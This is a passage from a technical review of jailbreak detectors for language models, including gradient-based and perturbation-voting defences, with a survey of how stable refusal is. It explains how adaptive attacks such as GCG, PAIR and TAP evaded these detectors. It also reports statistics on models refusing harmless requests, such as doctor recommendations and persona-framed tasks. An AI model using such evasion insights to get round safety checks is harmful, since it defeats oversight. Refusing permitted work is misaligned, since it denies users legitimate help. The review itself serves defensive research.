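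This does not show how small the pockets are. The noise vector μuᵢ has a length of about 0.02 × 64 = 1.28, and every token moves by that amount. Whether this is a slight change depends on the length of a typical token embedding, which Hu and colleagues do not report. The noise barely alters each token if embeddings are many times longer than 1.28. If they are about that length, a less surprising explanation is that the noise ruins the exact combination of tokens in a suffix but leaves the plain-language request readable, so the model refuses it as it normally does. This effect would still be useful to a detector, but it would be little evidence of what happens very close to the prompt.

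The published norms also cover only GCG, not AutoDAN, PAIR or TAP, the attacks the detector missed most often on Vicuna. The pockets may therefore be a feature of optimised suffixes rather than of jailbreaks in general.

### Sampling error on Vicuna

A prompt can get a high norm even if the noise has no effect on it. Suppose the model refuses the original and all its copies with the same probability p, so the true gradient is zero. Each measured refusal rate comes from ten answers and has a variance of p(1 − p)/10. The difference between two of them has twice that variance, and the ten squared differences add up to 2p(1 − p) on average. This gives a norm of about 320 × √(2p(1 − p)):

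| Refusal probability, with or without noise | Norm from sampling error alone |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 99 |
| 0.1 | 136 |
| 0.2 | 181 |
| 0.5 | 226 |

On Llama 2, where the threshold was 429, sampling error alone would rarely trigger a flag. On Vicuna, the threshold was 131, and a prompt that the model refuses 20% of the time would usually exceed it, even though small changes don't affect how often the model refuses. For such prompts, the gradient check is an indirect way to detect that the model sometimes refuses.

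One could directly lower the cutoff in the refusal check, so that two refusals in ten are enough for a flag. Sending the original prompt 110 times would use the same amount of computation and measure a refusal rate of 20% to within about four percentage points. The experiment without the gradient check doesn't test this, because it kept the cutoff at half and so allowed far fewer false positives. To show that noise adds information, one would have to compare the full detector with a refusal count at the same false positive rate. On Vicuna, part of the increase from 0.296 to 0.743 might disappear in that comparison. The GCG results would probably hold, since the median norm for GCG prompts is almost four times the highest value in the table.

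Another experiment by Hu and colleagues suggests that sampling error was not the main limit on detection. They increased the number of answers per prompt from 10 to 40 in two ways. Making more noisy copies raised the average detection rate by 0.137, while collecting more answers for a single copy raised it by only 0.026. Responses evidently varied enough between noise vectors for extra copies to help. The rates are averages over six attacks, so it is unclear whether this also holds for the fluent rewrites alone.

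### The developers' adaptive attacks

Hu and colleagues also tested versions of PAIR, TAP and GCG that took the detector into account. These are the shares of prompts refused, with the threshold again set for a 5% false positive rate:

| Attack | Llama 2, fixed | Llama 2, adaptive | Vicuna, fixed | Vicuna, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 0.770 | 0.778 | 0.694 | 0.356 |
| TAP | 0.950 | 0.898 | 0.570 | 0.562 |
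| GCG | 0.988 | 0.986 | 0.892 | 0.880 |

Adaptive PAIR raised its success rate on Vicuna from 31% to 64% without access to the model's internals. Since PAIR writes fluent prompts, this result fits the idea that a good pretext can be stable. Oddly, the adaptive version of TAP, a very similar attack, gained almost nothing. With 100 requests per attack, some of the difference could be due to chance in the searches.

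Adaptive GCG reduced the gradient norm, but not by enough to bring most prompts below the detection threshold. On Vicuna, the median fell from 876 to 636, and three-quarters of the prompts stayed above 375, nearly three times the threshold. On Llama 2, the median fell from 1,013 to 930, and the threshold was 429. Hu and colleagues explain that it is much harder to find a suffix that works on the original prompt and all its noisy copies.

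This is weak evidence that instability is a real constraint on optimised suffixes and not just a result of stopping early. The search may have missed a solution that exists, as Carlini and Wagner's first attack on the dropout detector for images did. Even if meaningless suffixes are hard to stabilise, that helps a defender little if the attacker can switch to a fluent prompt.

### GradSafe compares directions, not slopes

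*GradSafe* (Xie, Fang and colleagues, 2024) describes a second detector that uses gradients, but it does not measure local sensitivity. The detector pairs each prompt with the reply "Sure" and computes the gradient of the loss for that reply with respect to the model's weights. This gradient shows how training would change the weights to make "Sure" a more likely answer, whereas Gradient Cuff measures how the model's behaviour changes when the prompt changes.

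Xie and colleagues start with four reference prompts, two unsafe and two safe. They divide the weights of Llama 2 7B into about 2.5 million rows and columns and compute each one's gradient for every reference prompt. They then average the unsafe prompts' gradients and measure how closely each prompt's gradient aligns with that average, using cosine similarity, which runs from −1 to 1. They keep the rows and columns where the unsafe prompts score more than 1 point higher than the safe ones, about 12% of the rows and 4% of the columns. A new prompt's score is its average similarity to the unsafe gradients across these rows and columns, and the detector flags scores above 0.25.

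Cosine similarity compares the directions of gradients and ignores their lengths. In logistic regression, this discards the refusal probability. If the model refuses a prompt x with probability p, the loss for complying is −ln(1 − p), and its gradient with respect to the weights is p·x, so p affects only the gradient's length and the direction is that of x. In this simple model, GradSafe would measure how much a prompt resembles the unsafe reference prompts and would give no information about whether the refusal is stable. A deep network separates content from stability less cleanly, but GradSafe is clearly designed to detect content.

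The experiments fit that reading. On XSTest, a set of 200 unsafe and 250 safe prompts that tests for excessive refusals, GradSafe caught 95% of the unsafe prompts with a precision of 0.856, so it also flagged about 32 of the safe ones, or 13%. The unsafe prompts in XSTest are mostly short, undisguised requests. Xie and colleagues say they use "unsafe" and "jailbreak" interchangeably. On ToxicChat, a collection of real user prompts that includes some jailbreaks, GradSafe caught two-thirds of the unsafe prompts, and three-quarters of its flags were correct.

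Pairing the prompts with "I'm sorry" instead of "Sure" worked almost as well. The area under the precision-recall curve on XSTest was 0.914, compared with 0.936 for "Sure" and 0.687 for the neutral reply "I". On the version of Llama 2 without safety training, the figure was only 0.574, while random guessing would give 0.44. The signal therefore depends on what the model learned about refusing, and it appears for plain harmful requests that the model firmly rejects. GradSafe's success is evidence that a model's internals register harmful content, but not that jailbreaks lie in unstable regions.

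### Later tests on other attacks and models

Independent tests of both detectors found much weaker results. Zhang and colleagues ran them against ten attacks on four models, and these are the average AUCs:

| Model | Gradient Cuff | GradSafe |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.647 | 0.813 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.432 | 0.632 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.600 | 0.473 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.668 | 0.380 |

Several of the averages are below 0.5, so the detector tended to score attacks as safer than benign prompts. Results for single attacks vary even more. For SAA, which combines a hand-written template with a suffix found by random search, GradSafe had an AUC of 0.886 on Llama 2 and 0.012 on Vicuna. Gradient Cuff's AUC ranged from 0.187 for SAA on Llama 3 to 0.907 for requests in Zulu on Vicuna.

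There are two reasons to be cautious about the Gradient Cuff column. Zhang and colleagues were presenting a rival detector, which performed best in 31 of the 40 combinations. Their figures for GCG are also hard to reconcile. In the test with borderline prompts, Gradient Cuff caught 90% of GCG attacks while flagging 5% of ordinary benign prompts, which implies an AUC of at least 0.855 on those prompts. In the larger comparison, its AUC for GCG was 0.863 on Vicuna but 0.570 on Llama 2, which is the model used in the borderline test, according to their summary. The two tests used different benign prompts, which may account for some of the gap.

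Another possible cause is that an AUC is computed from a single score, while Gradient Cuff uses two checks. A prompt that the model refuses every time, with or without noise, has a gradient norm of zero. The refusal check would catch it, but a ranking by gradient norm alone would place it among the safest prompts. If the model consistently refuses many of the attacks, the AUC from this ranking could fall below 0.5 even if the complete detector worked well.

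*Advancing Jailbreak Strategies* (2025) combined GCG with PAIR and, separately, with another attack called WordGame. The two combinations succeeded 58% and 57% of the time against Vicuna protected by Gradient Cuff, but neither got past it on Llama 2 or Llama 3. This agrees with the original finding that the defence is much weaker on Vicuna.

Zhang and colleagues tested GradSafe against an adaptive attack by modifying GCG so that it also optimized for a lower GradSafe score. GradSafe caught 12% of the attacks on Llama 2 and none on Vicuna, with false positive rates of 3% and 4% respectively. Half of all attempts on Llama 2 and 81% of those on Vicuna succeeded against the model and escaped detection, so the attacker could evidently control the direction of the gradient.

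GradSafe was also much worse at distinguishing jailbreaks from real conversations than from AI-generated ones. Sheta, Deuja and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, applied it to Llama 3.1 8B with 537 multi-turn jailbreaks written by people. They scored the user's messages three at a time and took the highest score. The AUC was 0.98 against benign AI-generated conversations, but 0.76 against 2,000 real conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs. A threshold that flagged 9% of the AI-generated conversations flagged 91% of the real ones.

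Sheta and colleagues deliberately kept some WildChat conversations containing jailbreak templates or role-play safety tests as part of normal traffic. A few of the false positives may therefore be correct detections, but these can hardly explain a false positive rate of 91%. The artificial conversations were short, polished and about subjects such as cooking and travel, much like the safe reference prompts that GradSafe starts from. Scoring one message at a time worked better, with an AUC of 0.81, but caught only 51% of the attacks at a false positive rate of 10%.

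GradSafe did no better than chance on Crescendo, an automated attack that begins with innocent questions and gradually steers the conversation toward harmful material. For 149 successful Crescendo attacks, the AUC was 0.50 with single messages and 0.31 with groups of three, even though the attack had not been adapted to evade the detector. The messages are mild, and the harmful content appears mainly in the model's answers, which GradSafe does not examine in this set-up. Sheta and colleagues did not include Gradient Cuff. It might do better if the model were close to refusing the last message, or worse if the earlier turns had made the model less likely to refuse.

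On Qwen2.5 7B, GradSafe's AUC for the human-written attacks was between 0.55 and 0.59, even after Sheta and colleagues built new reference gradients for that model. These tests used only small open models from 2023 and 2024, and the results vary so much between models that they give little basis for predicting how either detector would perform on a current frontier model.

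## Comparing answers across altered copies of a prompt

Gradient Cuff alters a prompt's embeddings. A defender who can't do that can edit the text instead, send several edited copies to the model and compare the answers. SmoothLLM, RA-LLM, JailGuard and SemanticSmooth all do this, but they differ in how they edit the prompt and in how many copies must get a different answer before they block it.

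### The SmoothLLM vote

SmoothLLM, which Robey and colleagues introduced in 2023, has three steps:

1. Make N copies of the prompt and alter a random q% of the characters in each. One version replaces characters with random ones, another inserts extra characters, and a third overwrites a single continuous stretch.
2. Collect the model's answer to each copy and judge whether it is a jailbreak.
3. If more than half of the answers are jailbreaks, return one of them at random. Otherwise, return one of the others.

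The method deliberately returns some answers labelled "jailbreak" because the judge usually searches for refusal phrases and gives that label to every other answer, including answers to ordinary questions. Whether the returned answer is labelled a refusal or a jailbreak, it responds to an altered copy and never to the original prompt.

The effect of the vote depends on the chance that a single altered copy breaks the attack. If that chance is 0.8, at least six copies out of ten will break it 97% of the time. If it is 0.3, at least six will do so only 5% of the time. SmoothLLM treats a tie as a failed attack, so five copies out of ten are enough:

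| Chance that one copy breaks the attack | At least 6 of 10 | At least 5 of 10 | At least 10 of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 97% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 0.5 | 38% | 62% | 59% |
| 0.3 | 5% | 15% | 5% |

The vote only amplifies instability that the attack already has. Adding copies makes the defence nearly certain to work if a single altered copy usually breaks the attack, and nearly certain to fail if the attack usually survives.

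### What the guarantee covers

Robey and colleagues prove a formula for how often SmoothLLM stops an adversarial suffix. They assume that the suffix is k-unstable, meaning that the attack fails exactly when at least k of the suffix's characters change. The chance that one altered copy breaks the attack is then the chance that the random edits change at least k characters in the suffix.

For the attacks on Llama 2, the average prompt had 168 characters, 95 of them in the suffix. Altering 10% of the prompt changes 16 characters, about nine of which fall in the suffix. With ten copies and random replacement, the formula gives these results:

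| k | Chance that one copy breaks the attack | Chance that the vote stops the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.99 | almost 100% |
| 8 | 0.78 | 99% |
| 12 | 0.09 | 0.1% |

An attacker who could find a suffix that tolerates 11 changed characters instead of seven would go from almost always failing to almost always succeeding. The defender could respond by altering more characters, but this would also damage ordinary prompts. The guarantee covers suffixes whose fragility is known, and the defender doesn't know how fragile the next one will be. It also doesn't cover fluent rewrites such as those from PAIR, which have no separate suffix.

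### The original results and a re-test

GCG suffixes were fragile. Without a defence, they succeeded 98% of the time on Vicuna and 52% of the time on Llama 2. For some kinds of edit, changing 10% of the suffix's characters reduced success to below 1%. The full defence, with random replacement and more than six copies, also kept it below 1% on both models. Even two copies reduced it to 14% on Vicuna and 3% on Llama 2, because breaking the attack on one copy ties the vote, which is enough to stop it.

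SmoothLLM was less effective against PAIR. It halved the attack's success on Vicuna and GPT-4 and cut it by a factor of 29 on GPT-3.5. Across those three models and Llama 2, it reduced PAIR's success by 60%.

Robey and colleagues also ran an adaptive version of GCG. SmoothLLM has no usable gradient, so they optimised suffixes against a smooth approximation of it and then tested them on SmoothLLM itself. These suffixes worked no better than ordinary GCG suffixes. This is weak evidence of robustness, because the approximation may not have matched SmoothLLM closely enough to produce strong attacks.

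Hu and colleagues re-tested SmoothLLM for comparison with Gradient Cuff. They replaced 20% of the characters and used 110 copies, to match the number of answers that Gradient Cuff collects. These are the shares of prompts that ended in a refusal:

| Prompts | Llama 2 | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 0.932 | 0.556 |
| AutoDAN | 0.886 | 0.000 |
| PAIR | 0.596 | 0.248 |
| TAP | 0.840 | 0.430 |
| Base64 | 0.546 | 0.908 |
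| Translation | 0.780 | 0.338 |
| Average of the six attacks | 0.763 | 0.413 |
| Benign | 0.004 | 0.000 |

The average on Vicuna was far below Gradient Cuff's 0.743. The model may still have refused some altered copies of the AutoDAN prompts, despite the score of zero. If it had refused each copy with probability 0.3, the chance of at least 55 refusals among 110 copies would be about one in 100,000. A vote with that many copies discards any instability that affects fewer than half of them.

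The two defences also had different false positive rates. On Vicuna, SmoothLLM refused no benign prompts and Gradient Cuff refused 3.4%. SmoothLLM could probably have caught more attacks, with some false alarms, by requiring fewer refusals among the altered copies.

The 0.556 for GCG doesn't necessarily contradict the original result, because the two experiments counted different things. Hu and colleagues counted refusals. They explain that SmoothLLM's edits often destroy the harmful meaning of a request, so the model gives a harmless answer instead of refusing. Such an answer is neither a detection nor a successful attack.

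The edits also damage answers to ordinary questions. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam where random guessing would score 25%, Vicuna scored 30.3% and Llama 2 scored 27.1% with SmoothLLM, compared with 46.2% and 37.8% with Gradient Cuff. Lighter edits do less damage. When Robey and colleagues altered 5% of the characters in a test of everyday physical reasoning, Vicuna's score fell from 77.4% to 71.9%. Most of this loss comes from answering an altered copy. A detector could use the copies only to decide whether to block the prompt, and the model could then answer the original if it isn't blocked.

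### Dropping words and refusing sooner

*Defending Against Alignment-Breaking Attacks via Robustly Aligned LLM* (Cao, Cao and colleagues, 2023) introduced a defence of this kind, RA-LLM, which first checks whether the model refuses the unaltered prompt. If it doesn't, RA-LLM makes 20 copies, deletes a random 30% of the tokens from each, and looks for a refusal phrase at the start of each answer. It rejects the prompt if the model refuses at least five copies (more than 20%). Generating only the first few tokens of each answer kept the extra time below 20%.

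If the model refuses each of 20 altered copies of a jailbreak with probability 0.3, RA-LLM's lower threshold means it will reject the jailbreak 76% of the time. A majority vote would reject it only 5% of the time.

Cao and colleagues tested RA-LLM on GCG suffixes and on hand-written jailbreaks. For the hand-written ones, they took the five most popular prompts from a public website and combined each with 30 harmful requests.

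| Attack | Model | Success without RA-LLM | Success with RA-LLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG, one suffix per request | Vicuna | 98.7% | 10.7% |
| GCG, one suffix per request | Guanaco | 96.0% | 6.7% |
| GCG, shared suffix | Vicuna | 83.3% | 11.3% |
| GCG, shared suffix | Guanaco | 78.7% | 8.7% |
| Hand-written | Vicuna | 98.7% | 12.0% |
| Hand-written | Guanaco | 94.7% | 9.3% |
| Hand-written | GPT-3.5 | 82.0% | 8.0% |

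RA-LLM worked about as well on hand-written prompts as on GCG suffixes, although a pretext should survive edits better than a suffix. This may be because deleting 30% of the tokens is a large edit and the threshold for rejecting a prompt was low. These results don't show whether the edit size or the threshold mattered more.

With RA-LLM, the share of benign prompts answered fell by 0.6 percentage points on Vicuna and 3.3 on Guanaco, and stayed at 99.3% on GPT-3.5. Those prompts must have been easy, since Vicuna and GPT-3.5 answered nearly all of them without the defence. A low threshold is riskier for borderline prompts. If a model refuses a harmless prompt 20% of the time, and deleting words doesn't change that rate, RA-LLM would reject the prompt about half the time, either at the first check or because the model refused at least five of the 20 copies by chance.

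RA-LLM also comes with a theorem, but it covers very few cases. The proof relies on copies that have lost every adversarial token and contain only parts of the original request, which the model refuses as usual. For the theorem to apply, the chance of deleting every adversarial token must exceed the 20% threshold. With 30% of tokens deleted, that chance is 30% for a single adversarial token and less than 9% for two. At the default settings, the theorem can therefore apply only to adversarial text that is one token long. In the experiments, the defense also worked against much longer adversarial text, presumably because most attacks fail well before all their tokens are deleted.

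Cao and colleagues tried to defeat RA-LLM by repeating the suffix so that parts of it would survive the deletions, but two repetitions cut its success on the undefended model from 100% to 46%. They also ran TAP and AutoDAN directly against the defended model, and neither found a working prompt. They suspect that the fixed refusal message gave these programs no indication of which attempts were closer to succeeding. If so, the failed searches are only weak evidence that stable jailbreaks don't exist.

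### Measuring how much the answers differ

*JailGuard* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compares the content of the answers instead of counting refusals. (This is a different team from the one that re-tested Gradient Cuff and GradSafe.) By default, it makes eight copies of a prompt. It picks an edit for each copy at random, with fixed probabilities: inserting punctuation, inserting the string "[Mask]", or translating the prompt into another language and back. It inserts "[Mask]" more often in sentences that contain the prompt's most frequent words, because jailbreak templates tend to be repetitive.

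JailGuard converts each answer into a list of numbers by averaging vectors that represent its words. It then computes the cosine similarity between every pair of answers, which gives each answer a row of eight similarities, and rescales each row to add up to 1. Finally, it compares the rows in pairs using the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x)),

which is zero if two rows are identical and grows as they differ. JailGuard flags the prompt if any pair of rows has a divergence of at least 0.02.

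Suppose seven answers are the same and the eighth has a similarity of 0.7 to each. The largest divergence is about 0.03, so JailGuard flags the prompt. With a similarity of 0.8, the largest divergence is about 0.012 and the prompt passes. So one unusual answer in eight can be enough to flag a prompt, whereas SmoothLLM would need four refusals. If the model refuses all eight copies, the answers are similar and the divergence is low, so JailGuard has a separate rule that flags such prompts.

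The text part of the test set contained 2,000 jailbreaks, 2,000 prompt injections and 6,000 benign instructions. A prompt injection redirects the model to a different task and need not ask for anything harmful. Zhang and colleagues kept only attacks that had worked on GPT-3.5. The results for different kinds of edit were as follows, with some false positive rates calculated from the published precision and recall:

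| Edit | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Inserting punctuation | 66% | 8% |
| Inserting "[Mask]", more often in key sentences | 79% | 12% |
| Replacing words with synonyms | 79% | 28% |
| Translating there and back | 83% | 21% |
| JailGuard's default mixture | 86% | 14% |

SmoothLLM's most accurate version caught 45% of the same attacks, with a false positive rate of about 6%. It was at a particular disadvantage with prompt injections, because when the alterations break an injection, the model usually gives an ordinary answer instead of a refusal. When Zhang and colleagues kept JailGuard's altered copies but counted refusals as SmoothLLM does, the true positive rate fell from 86% to 42%. Much of JailGuard's advantage therefore comes from measuring more than the sensitivity of refusal.

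That broader measurement also produces false positives. A request to suggest names for a group chat gets different answers every time, even if nobody alters it, and JailGuard counts this variety as instability. More copies make the problem worse because a single unusual pair of answers is enough to trigger a flag. In a smaller test, going from two copies to 32 raised the true positive rate from 66% to 100%, but for most types of edit, overall accuracy peaked between six and 14 copies and then declined.

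JailGuard also missed jailbreaks with only mildly harmful requests. One was a request, as part of a story, for ways a character might carry valuables across a border without arousing suspicion. The model tended to treat such requests as benign, so the altered copies drew similar answers. Such a jailbreak is close to the boundary of what the model accepts, yet it is stable by this measure.

### Larger edits and fluent jailbreaks

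In JailGuard's tests, edits to whole words or sentences detected fluent attacks well. Replacing words with synonyms detected 97% of TAP prompts, and translation detected 90% of attacks based on hand-written templates. Inserting punctuation did badly on long templates. But synonyms and translation also caused the most false alarms, so they may have done better partly because they changed the answers to every kind of prompt.

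Ji, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing*, tested a wider range of rewrites meant to preserve a prompt's meaning. The seven kinds include correcting the spelling, paraphrasing and summarising. Their defence, SemanticSmooth, has the model itself rewrite the prompt several times and then, like SmoothLLM, takes a majority vote. GPT-3.5 judges whether each answer is a refusal.

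They used attacks on 50 harmful requests. The table gives the percentage of attacks that still succeeded on Vicuna 13B. The last column measures helpfulness on ordinary prompts by the percentage of answers that GPT-4 preferred to those of an older model.

| Defence | GCG | PAIR | AutoDAN | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 100 | 86.9 |
| SmoothLLM, random replacement | 0 | 46 | 56 | 58.7 |
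| Spelling correction | 14 | 52 | 50 | 81.9 |
| Paraphrase | 12 | 40 | 52 | 76.0 |
| Summary | 4 | 28 | 28 | 63.1 |
| All seven, chosen at random | 8 | 44 | 44 | 68.2 |
| All seven, chosen by a trained network | 2 | 20 | 26 | 84.4 |

Paraphrases did about as well as random character changes against PAIR and AutoDAN, given that each figure comes from 50 requests and has a standard error of up to seven points. Preserving the meaning therefore did not by itmake fluent jailbreaks easier to stop, but paraphrases did much less damage to ordinary prompts. Summaries were clearly better at stopping fluent attacks. Ji and colleagues suggest this is because a summary can leave out the fictional setting that misled the model, but the summary in their example kept a shorter version of the setting, so this may not always happen.

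The last row needs a different interpretation because a small network reads each prompt and decides which rewrites to use. Ji and colleagues trained it on GCG and PAIR attacks and on benign instructions, rewarding it when the model refused the attacks and answered the benign prompts correctly. It learned to choose summaries and reformatting for attacks, and spelling corrections and changes of verb tense for benign prompts. The defence therefore makes large changes to prompts that look like attacks and small changes to the rest. This means the network partly detects jailbreaks from their text before the model answers. Choosing the rewrites at random removed much of the benefit.

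Ji and colleagues also ran PAIR and AutoDAN, without special changes, directly against models defended by SemanticSmooth. On Vicuna, PAIR succeeded on 34% of the requests and AutoDAN on 42% when the defence used its trained network, compared with 76% and 90% without a defence.

A test based on summaries is hardly local, because removing several sentences of a pretext changes much of the prompt's text even if the underlying request is the same. The test then measures whether the model would refuse a plainer version of the request, which is useful to know but has little to do with whether the jailbreak sits in a small, unstable region. A defender could judge a plainer version more directly by having a model restate what the user wants and evaluating the restatement.

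### Broken attacks and removed disguises

A model may refuse an altered copy of a jailbreak prompt because the edit stopped the disguise from working, or because the edit removed the disguise and exposed the harmful request. Both kinds of refusal help a defender, but only the first is evidence that the jailbreak was unstable. The model would refuse the exposed request however stable the jailbreak had been.

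The best evidence that altering a prompt can break an attack comes from GCG. When Robey and colleagues changed a tenth of a suffix's characters and left the request intact, the attack almost always failed. The paraphrases made by Ji and colleagues support the same conclusion. In 83 of 100 cases, Vicuna's paraphrase turned the meaningless suffix into a readable instruction, such as to use a cheerful tone or to write the answer as a software test. These instructions were related to the answers, since people who saw an answer and two paraphrases picked the matching paraphrase 74% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. But only 12% of GCG attacks succeeded against a vote over paraphrased copies. Because the attack usually failed even though the paraphrase kept much of the suffix's apparent meaning, the suffix's exact wording must have mattered.

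For fluent jailbreaks, the evidence better supports the explanation that altering the prompt removes its disguise. Paraphrasing, which keeps the pretext, stopped about half of the AutoDAN attacks on Vicuna, while summarizing, which can discard it, stopped 72%. RA-LLM's success against hand-written prompts is harder to explain, because deleting 30% of the tokens could either disrupt a role-play scenario or remove its essential instructions.

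The distinction also affects what an attacker would have to do. If altering the prompt would stop the attack from working, the attacker would look for wording that works across many altered copies. If it would instead expose a disguised request, the attacker would tie the request so closely to the pretext that no faithful summary could separate them.

Some edits damage the request itself. The model may then give a harmless answer, as Hu and colleagues observed, or reply that it can't understand the question. Robey and colleagues found that heavy edits often led to a reply about "unrelated words and symbols", which several common judges classify as a successful jailbreak.

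The model may also refuse an altered copy because its answers vary randomly, not because of the edit. RA-LLM samples the unaltered prompt only once, and the other three methods base their decision on altered copies alone. The results of all four therefore can't show how much of the signal comes from local sensitivity and how much from a model that sometimes refuses the unaltered prompt too.

### Newer models

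Nearly all of these results come from models released in 2023 or earlier. The newest model tested is an August 2024 version of GPT-4o. When Zhang and colleagues tested JailGuard's edits on it with 100 attacks, detection improved by 2% to 13%, depending on the edit. But they had chosen attacks that worked on GPT-3.5, and GPT-4o may have refused some of them. JailGuard would count those refusals as detections, because it flags any prompt whose copies are all refused. The test included no benign prompts, so it gives no false positive rate.

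Some newer work looks for failed refusals in the model's internal activity instead of in its answers to altered copies of a prompt. *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* (Sun, Lu and colleagues, 2026) groups a model's internal features by function and compares their activity in normal and faulty responses. It reports, mainly from work with Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models, that refusal failures have a distinctive pattern of internal activity that a detector can use.

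## How refusal varies around ordinary, borderline and harmful prompts

A sensitivity detector works only if refusal is stable around benign prompts and unstable around adversarial ones. Several groups, though not studying detectors, have measured how much refusal varies when they repeat or reword a prompt, or change the system prompt or the earlier conversation. Their results help predict which harmless prompts a detector would mistake for jailbreaks.

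### Asking the same question again

Most prompts get the same verdict every time. In Larsen's tests of undisguised harmful requests, much of the variation was between refusing and answering in part. The share of requests with mixed verdicts averaged 24.9% when he counted refusals, partial answers and compliance separately. It fell to 17.8% when he counted partial answers as compliance and to 11.4% when he counted them as refusals.

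Larsen also found that the requests a model complied with more often were less stable, and concluded that models waver on borderline requests. This pattern is partly a result of the high refusal rates. The models refused about 79% to 93% of the time, so a request that got any compliant answers usually got some refusals too.

Larsen's results showed that some variation remains at temperature zero, when sampling is turned off. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) reports that 1.0% to 4.3% of refusal verdicts on encoded prompts changed between runs at that setting. A detector that compares one answer to a prompt with one answer to each altered copy would count some of these changes as sensitivity to the alterations.

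*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) has the best figures for recent models. In August 2026, Jordan sent 7,664 prompts from public test collections to six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Whenever a model refused a prompt from outside the harmful collections, Jordan sent it the same prompt four more times. GPT-5.6 Sol gave mixed answers to 1.9% of these prompts, Gemini 3.1 Pro to 15.0%, and the other four models to between 9% and 11%. The judges disagreed most about answers that were neither clear refusals nor clear compliance. The share of prompts with mixed answers rose to between 22% and 35% across the six models under the loosest rule for counting those unclear answers.

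Prompts that a model sometimes refused and sometimes answered made up 0.1% to 2.0% of the 7,063 prompts outside the harmful collections. This is an undercount because Jordan repeated only the prompts that a model refused the first time. A model that refuses a prompt 20% of the time will usually answer it on the first try, so the count misses most such prompts.

*Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* also suggests that models refuse few prompts about half the time. The paper grades requests on five levels from harmless to harmful. Models refused requests at the fourth level 57% of the time on average, which the paper calls genuine uncertainty. But each model refused at most one request between 40% and 60% of the time, so the average must combine requests that the models mostly refused with others that they mostly answered.

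This helps a detector, since the gradient norm in the logistic example is highest for a prompt that the model refuses half the time. But it does not remove the problem, because with Gradient Cuff's threshold on Vicuna, sampling error alone would usually cause a prompt to be flagged if the model refuses it one time in five.

### Changing the wording

Rewording a prompt can affect refusal far more than repeating it. *Understanding AI Provider Recommendations in Local Service Markets* (2026) covers requests for recommendations of doctors, nursing homes, restaurants and other local services. The refusal rate was 31% for doctors, 40% for nursing homes and zero for restaurants, and almost all of the variation came from the phrasing. The AI never refused requests for a list. For doctors and nursing homes, it refused between 64% and 84% of requests for advice and questions about trust. A defence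 that votes over paraphrases, as SemanticSmooth does, could therefore get sharply conflicting responses to paraphrases of an everyday question about finding a doctor.

Anonto and colleagues tried to measure this kind of inconsistency for borderline prompts. They took 2,000 harmless prompts from three public collections and generated paraphrases, keeping those that passed checks on meaning and safety. For each prompt that a model refused, they found the five most similar prompts that it had accepted. They scored how differently the model processed the refused and accepted prompts, using its token embeddings, its next-token probabilities and how improbable the text was under the model. Their "confusion rate" is the share of refused prompts that score at least 0.75.

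Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B both refused about 4.7% of the prompts, but their confusion rates were 41% and 0.4%. Anonto and colleagues conclude that two models can refuse equally often while one is much less consistent. The confusion rates exaggerate the difference, though. The average scores were 0.737 and 0.670, and because the cutoff lies just above Mistral's average, a modest difference in scores becomes a hundredfold difference in rates. The score also doesn't measure how often a model switches between refusing and complying across paraphrases of one request, which is what a detector would pick up.

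They also report that refusals of low-risk wordings contradicted nearby accepted prompts more often than refusals of risky-looking ones did, with confusion rates of around 60% and 28%. But the rate was 27% for another low-risk group, paraphrases that shared few words with the original, so shared wording seems to explain the difference at least as well as risk does. If low risk did raise the confusion rate in general, a sensitivity detector would make its worst mistakes on the safest prompts. The groups were also tiny, with between 11 and 32 refusals each, as calculated from the published percentages.

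*Prompt Injection Evaluations* (2026) examines how GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o respond to small changes that preserve a prompt's meaning. It finds that the instability is very uneven, so an average flip rate can hide a small group of prompts for which a slight rewording often changes the outcome. GPT-4.1 varied more than GPT-4o, in large part because it gave partial answers nearly twice as often.

Some rewordings change what the user is asking for, so a different verdict doesn't indicate instability. Jordan took 265 cases in which a model sometimes refused to supply something usable, such as instructions or code, and rewrote each request to ask for an explanation of the same topic. In 263 cases, the model no longer refused at all. A detector that makes large edits to a prompt would need to distinguish this kind of reversal from an unstable decision about one request.

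### Personas, system prompts and earlier messages

In *No for Some, Yes for Others*, Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025) asked 16 open models to do three harmless classification tasks, such as rating how offensive a text is. They used nine phrasings and told the model to adopt one of 15 personas defined by gender, race, religion or disability. On the offensiveness task, adding a persona raised Gemma 2 9B's refusal rate from nearly zero to 13% and Llama 3 8B's from 9% to 23%. Refusal rates also varied by persona, averaging 14.7% for a Black persona and 4.2% for an able-bodied one across models and tasks.

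The choice of model made a larger difference. With personas, Llama 2 13B refused 87% of the offensiveness prompts and Llama 3.2 3B refused 0.1%. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues conclude that earlier work had overestimated the effect of personas, which weakened as models became more capable. Gemma was an exception, since its second generation refused more than its first.

The system prompt has a similarly uneven effect on jailbreaks. Park and colleagues tested 21 combinations of model and attack, and in 18 of them at least one of five personality descriptions made the attack succeed more often than it did without one. Ordinary role descriptions from a public collection also had large effects. One attack succeeded 14% of the time without a role, 64% when the system prompt described a philosophy tutor, and 4% when it described a performance engineer.

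How fragile these jailbreaks were depended on the model. The attack whose success rate against Llama 2 7B rose from 2% to 58% succeeded against Vicuna 94% to 98% of the time under every system prompt. A new system prompt is a much larger change than a few altered characters, so this result doesn't directly test whether jailbreaks occupy small regions. But it shows that a jailbreak can survive a substantial change in context on a weakly defended model. It also gives developers reason to recheck a detector's threshold whenever the system prompt changes.

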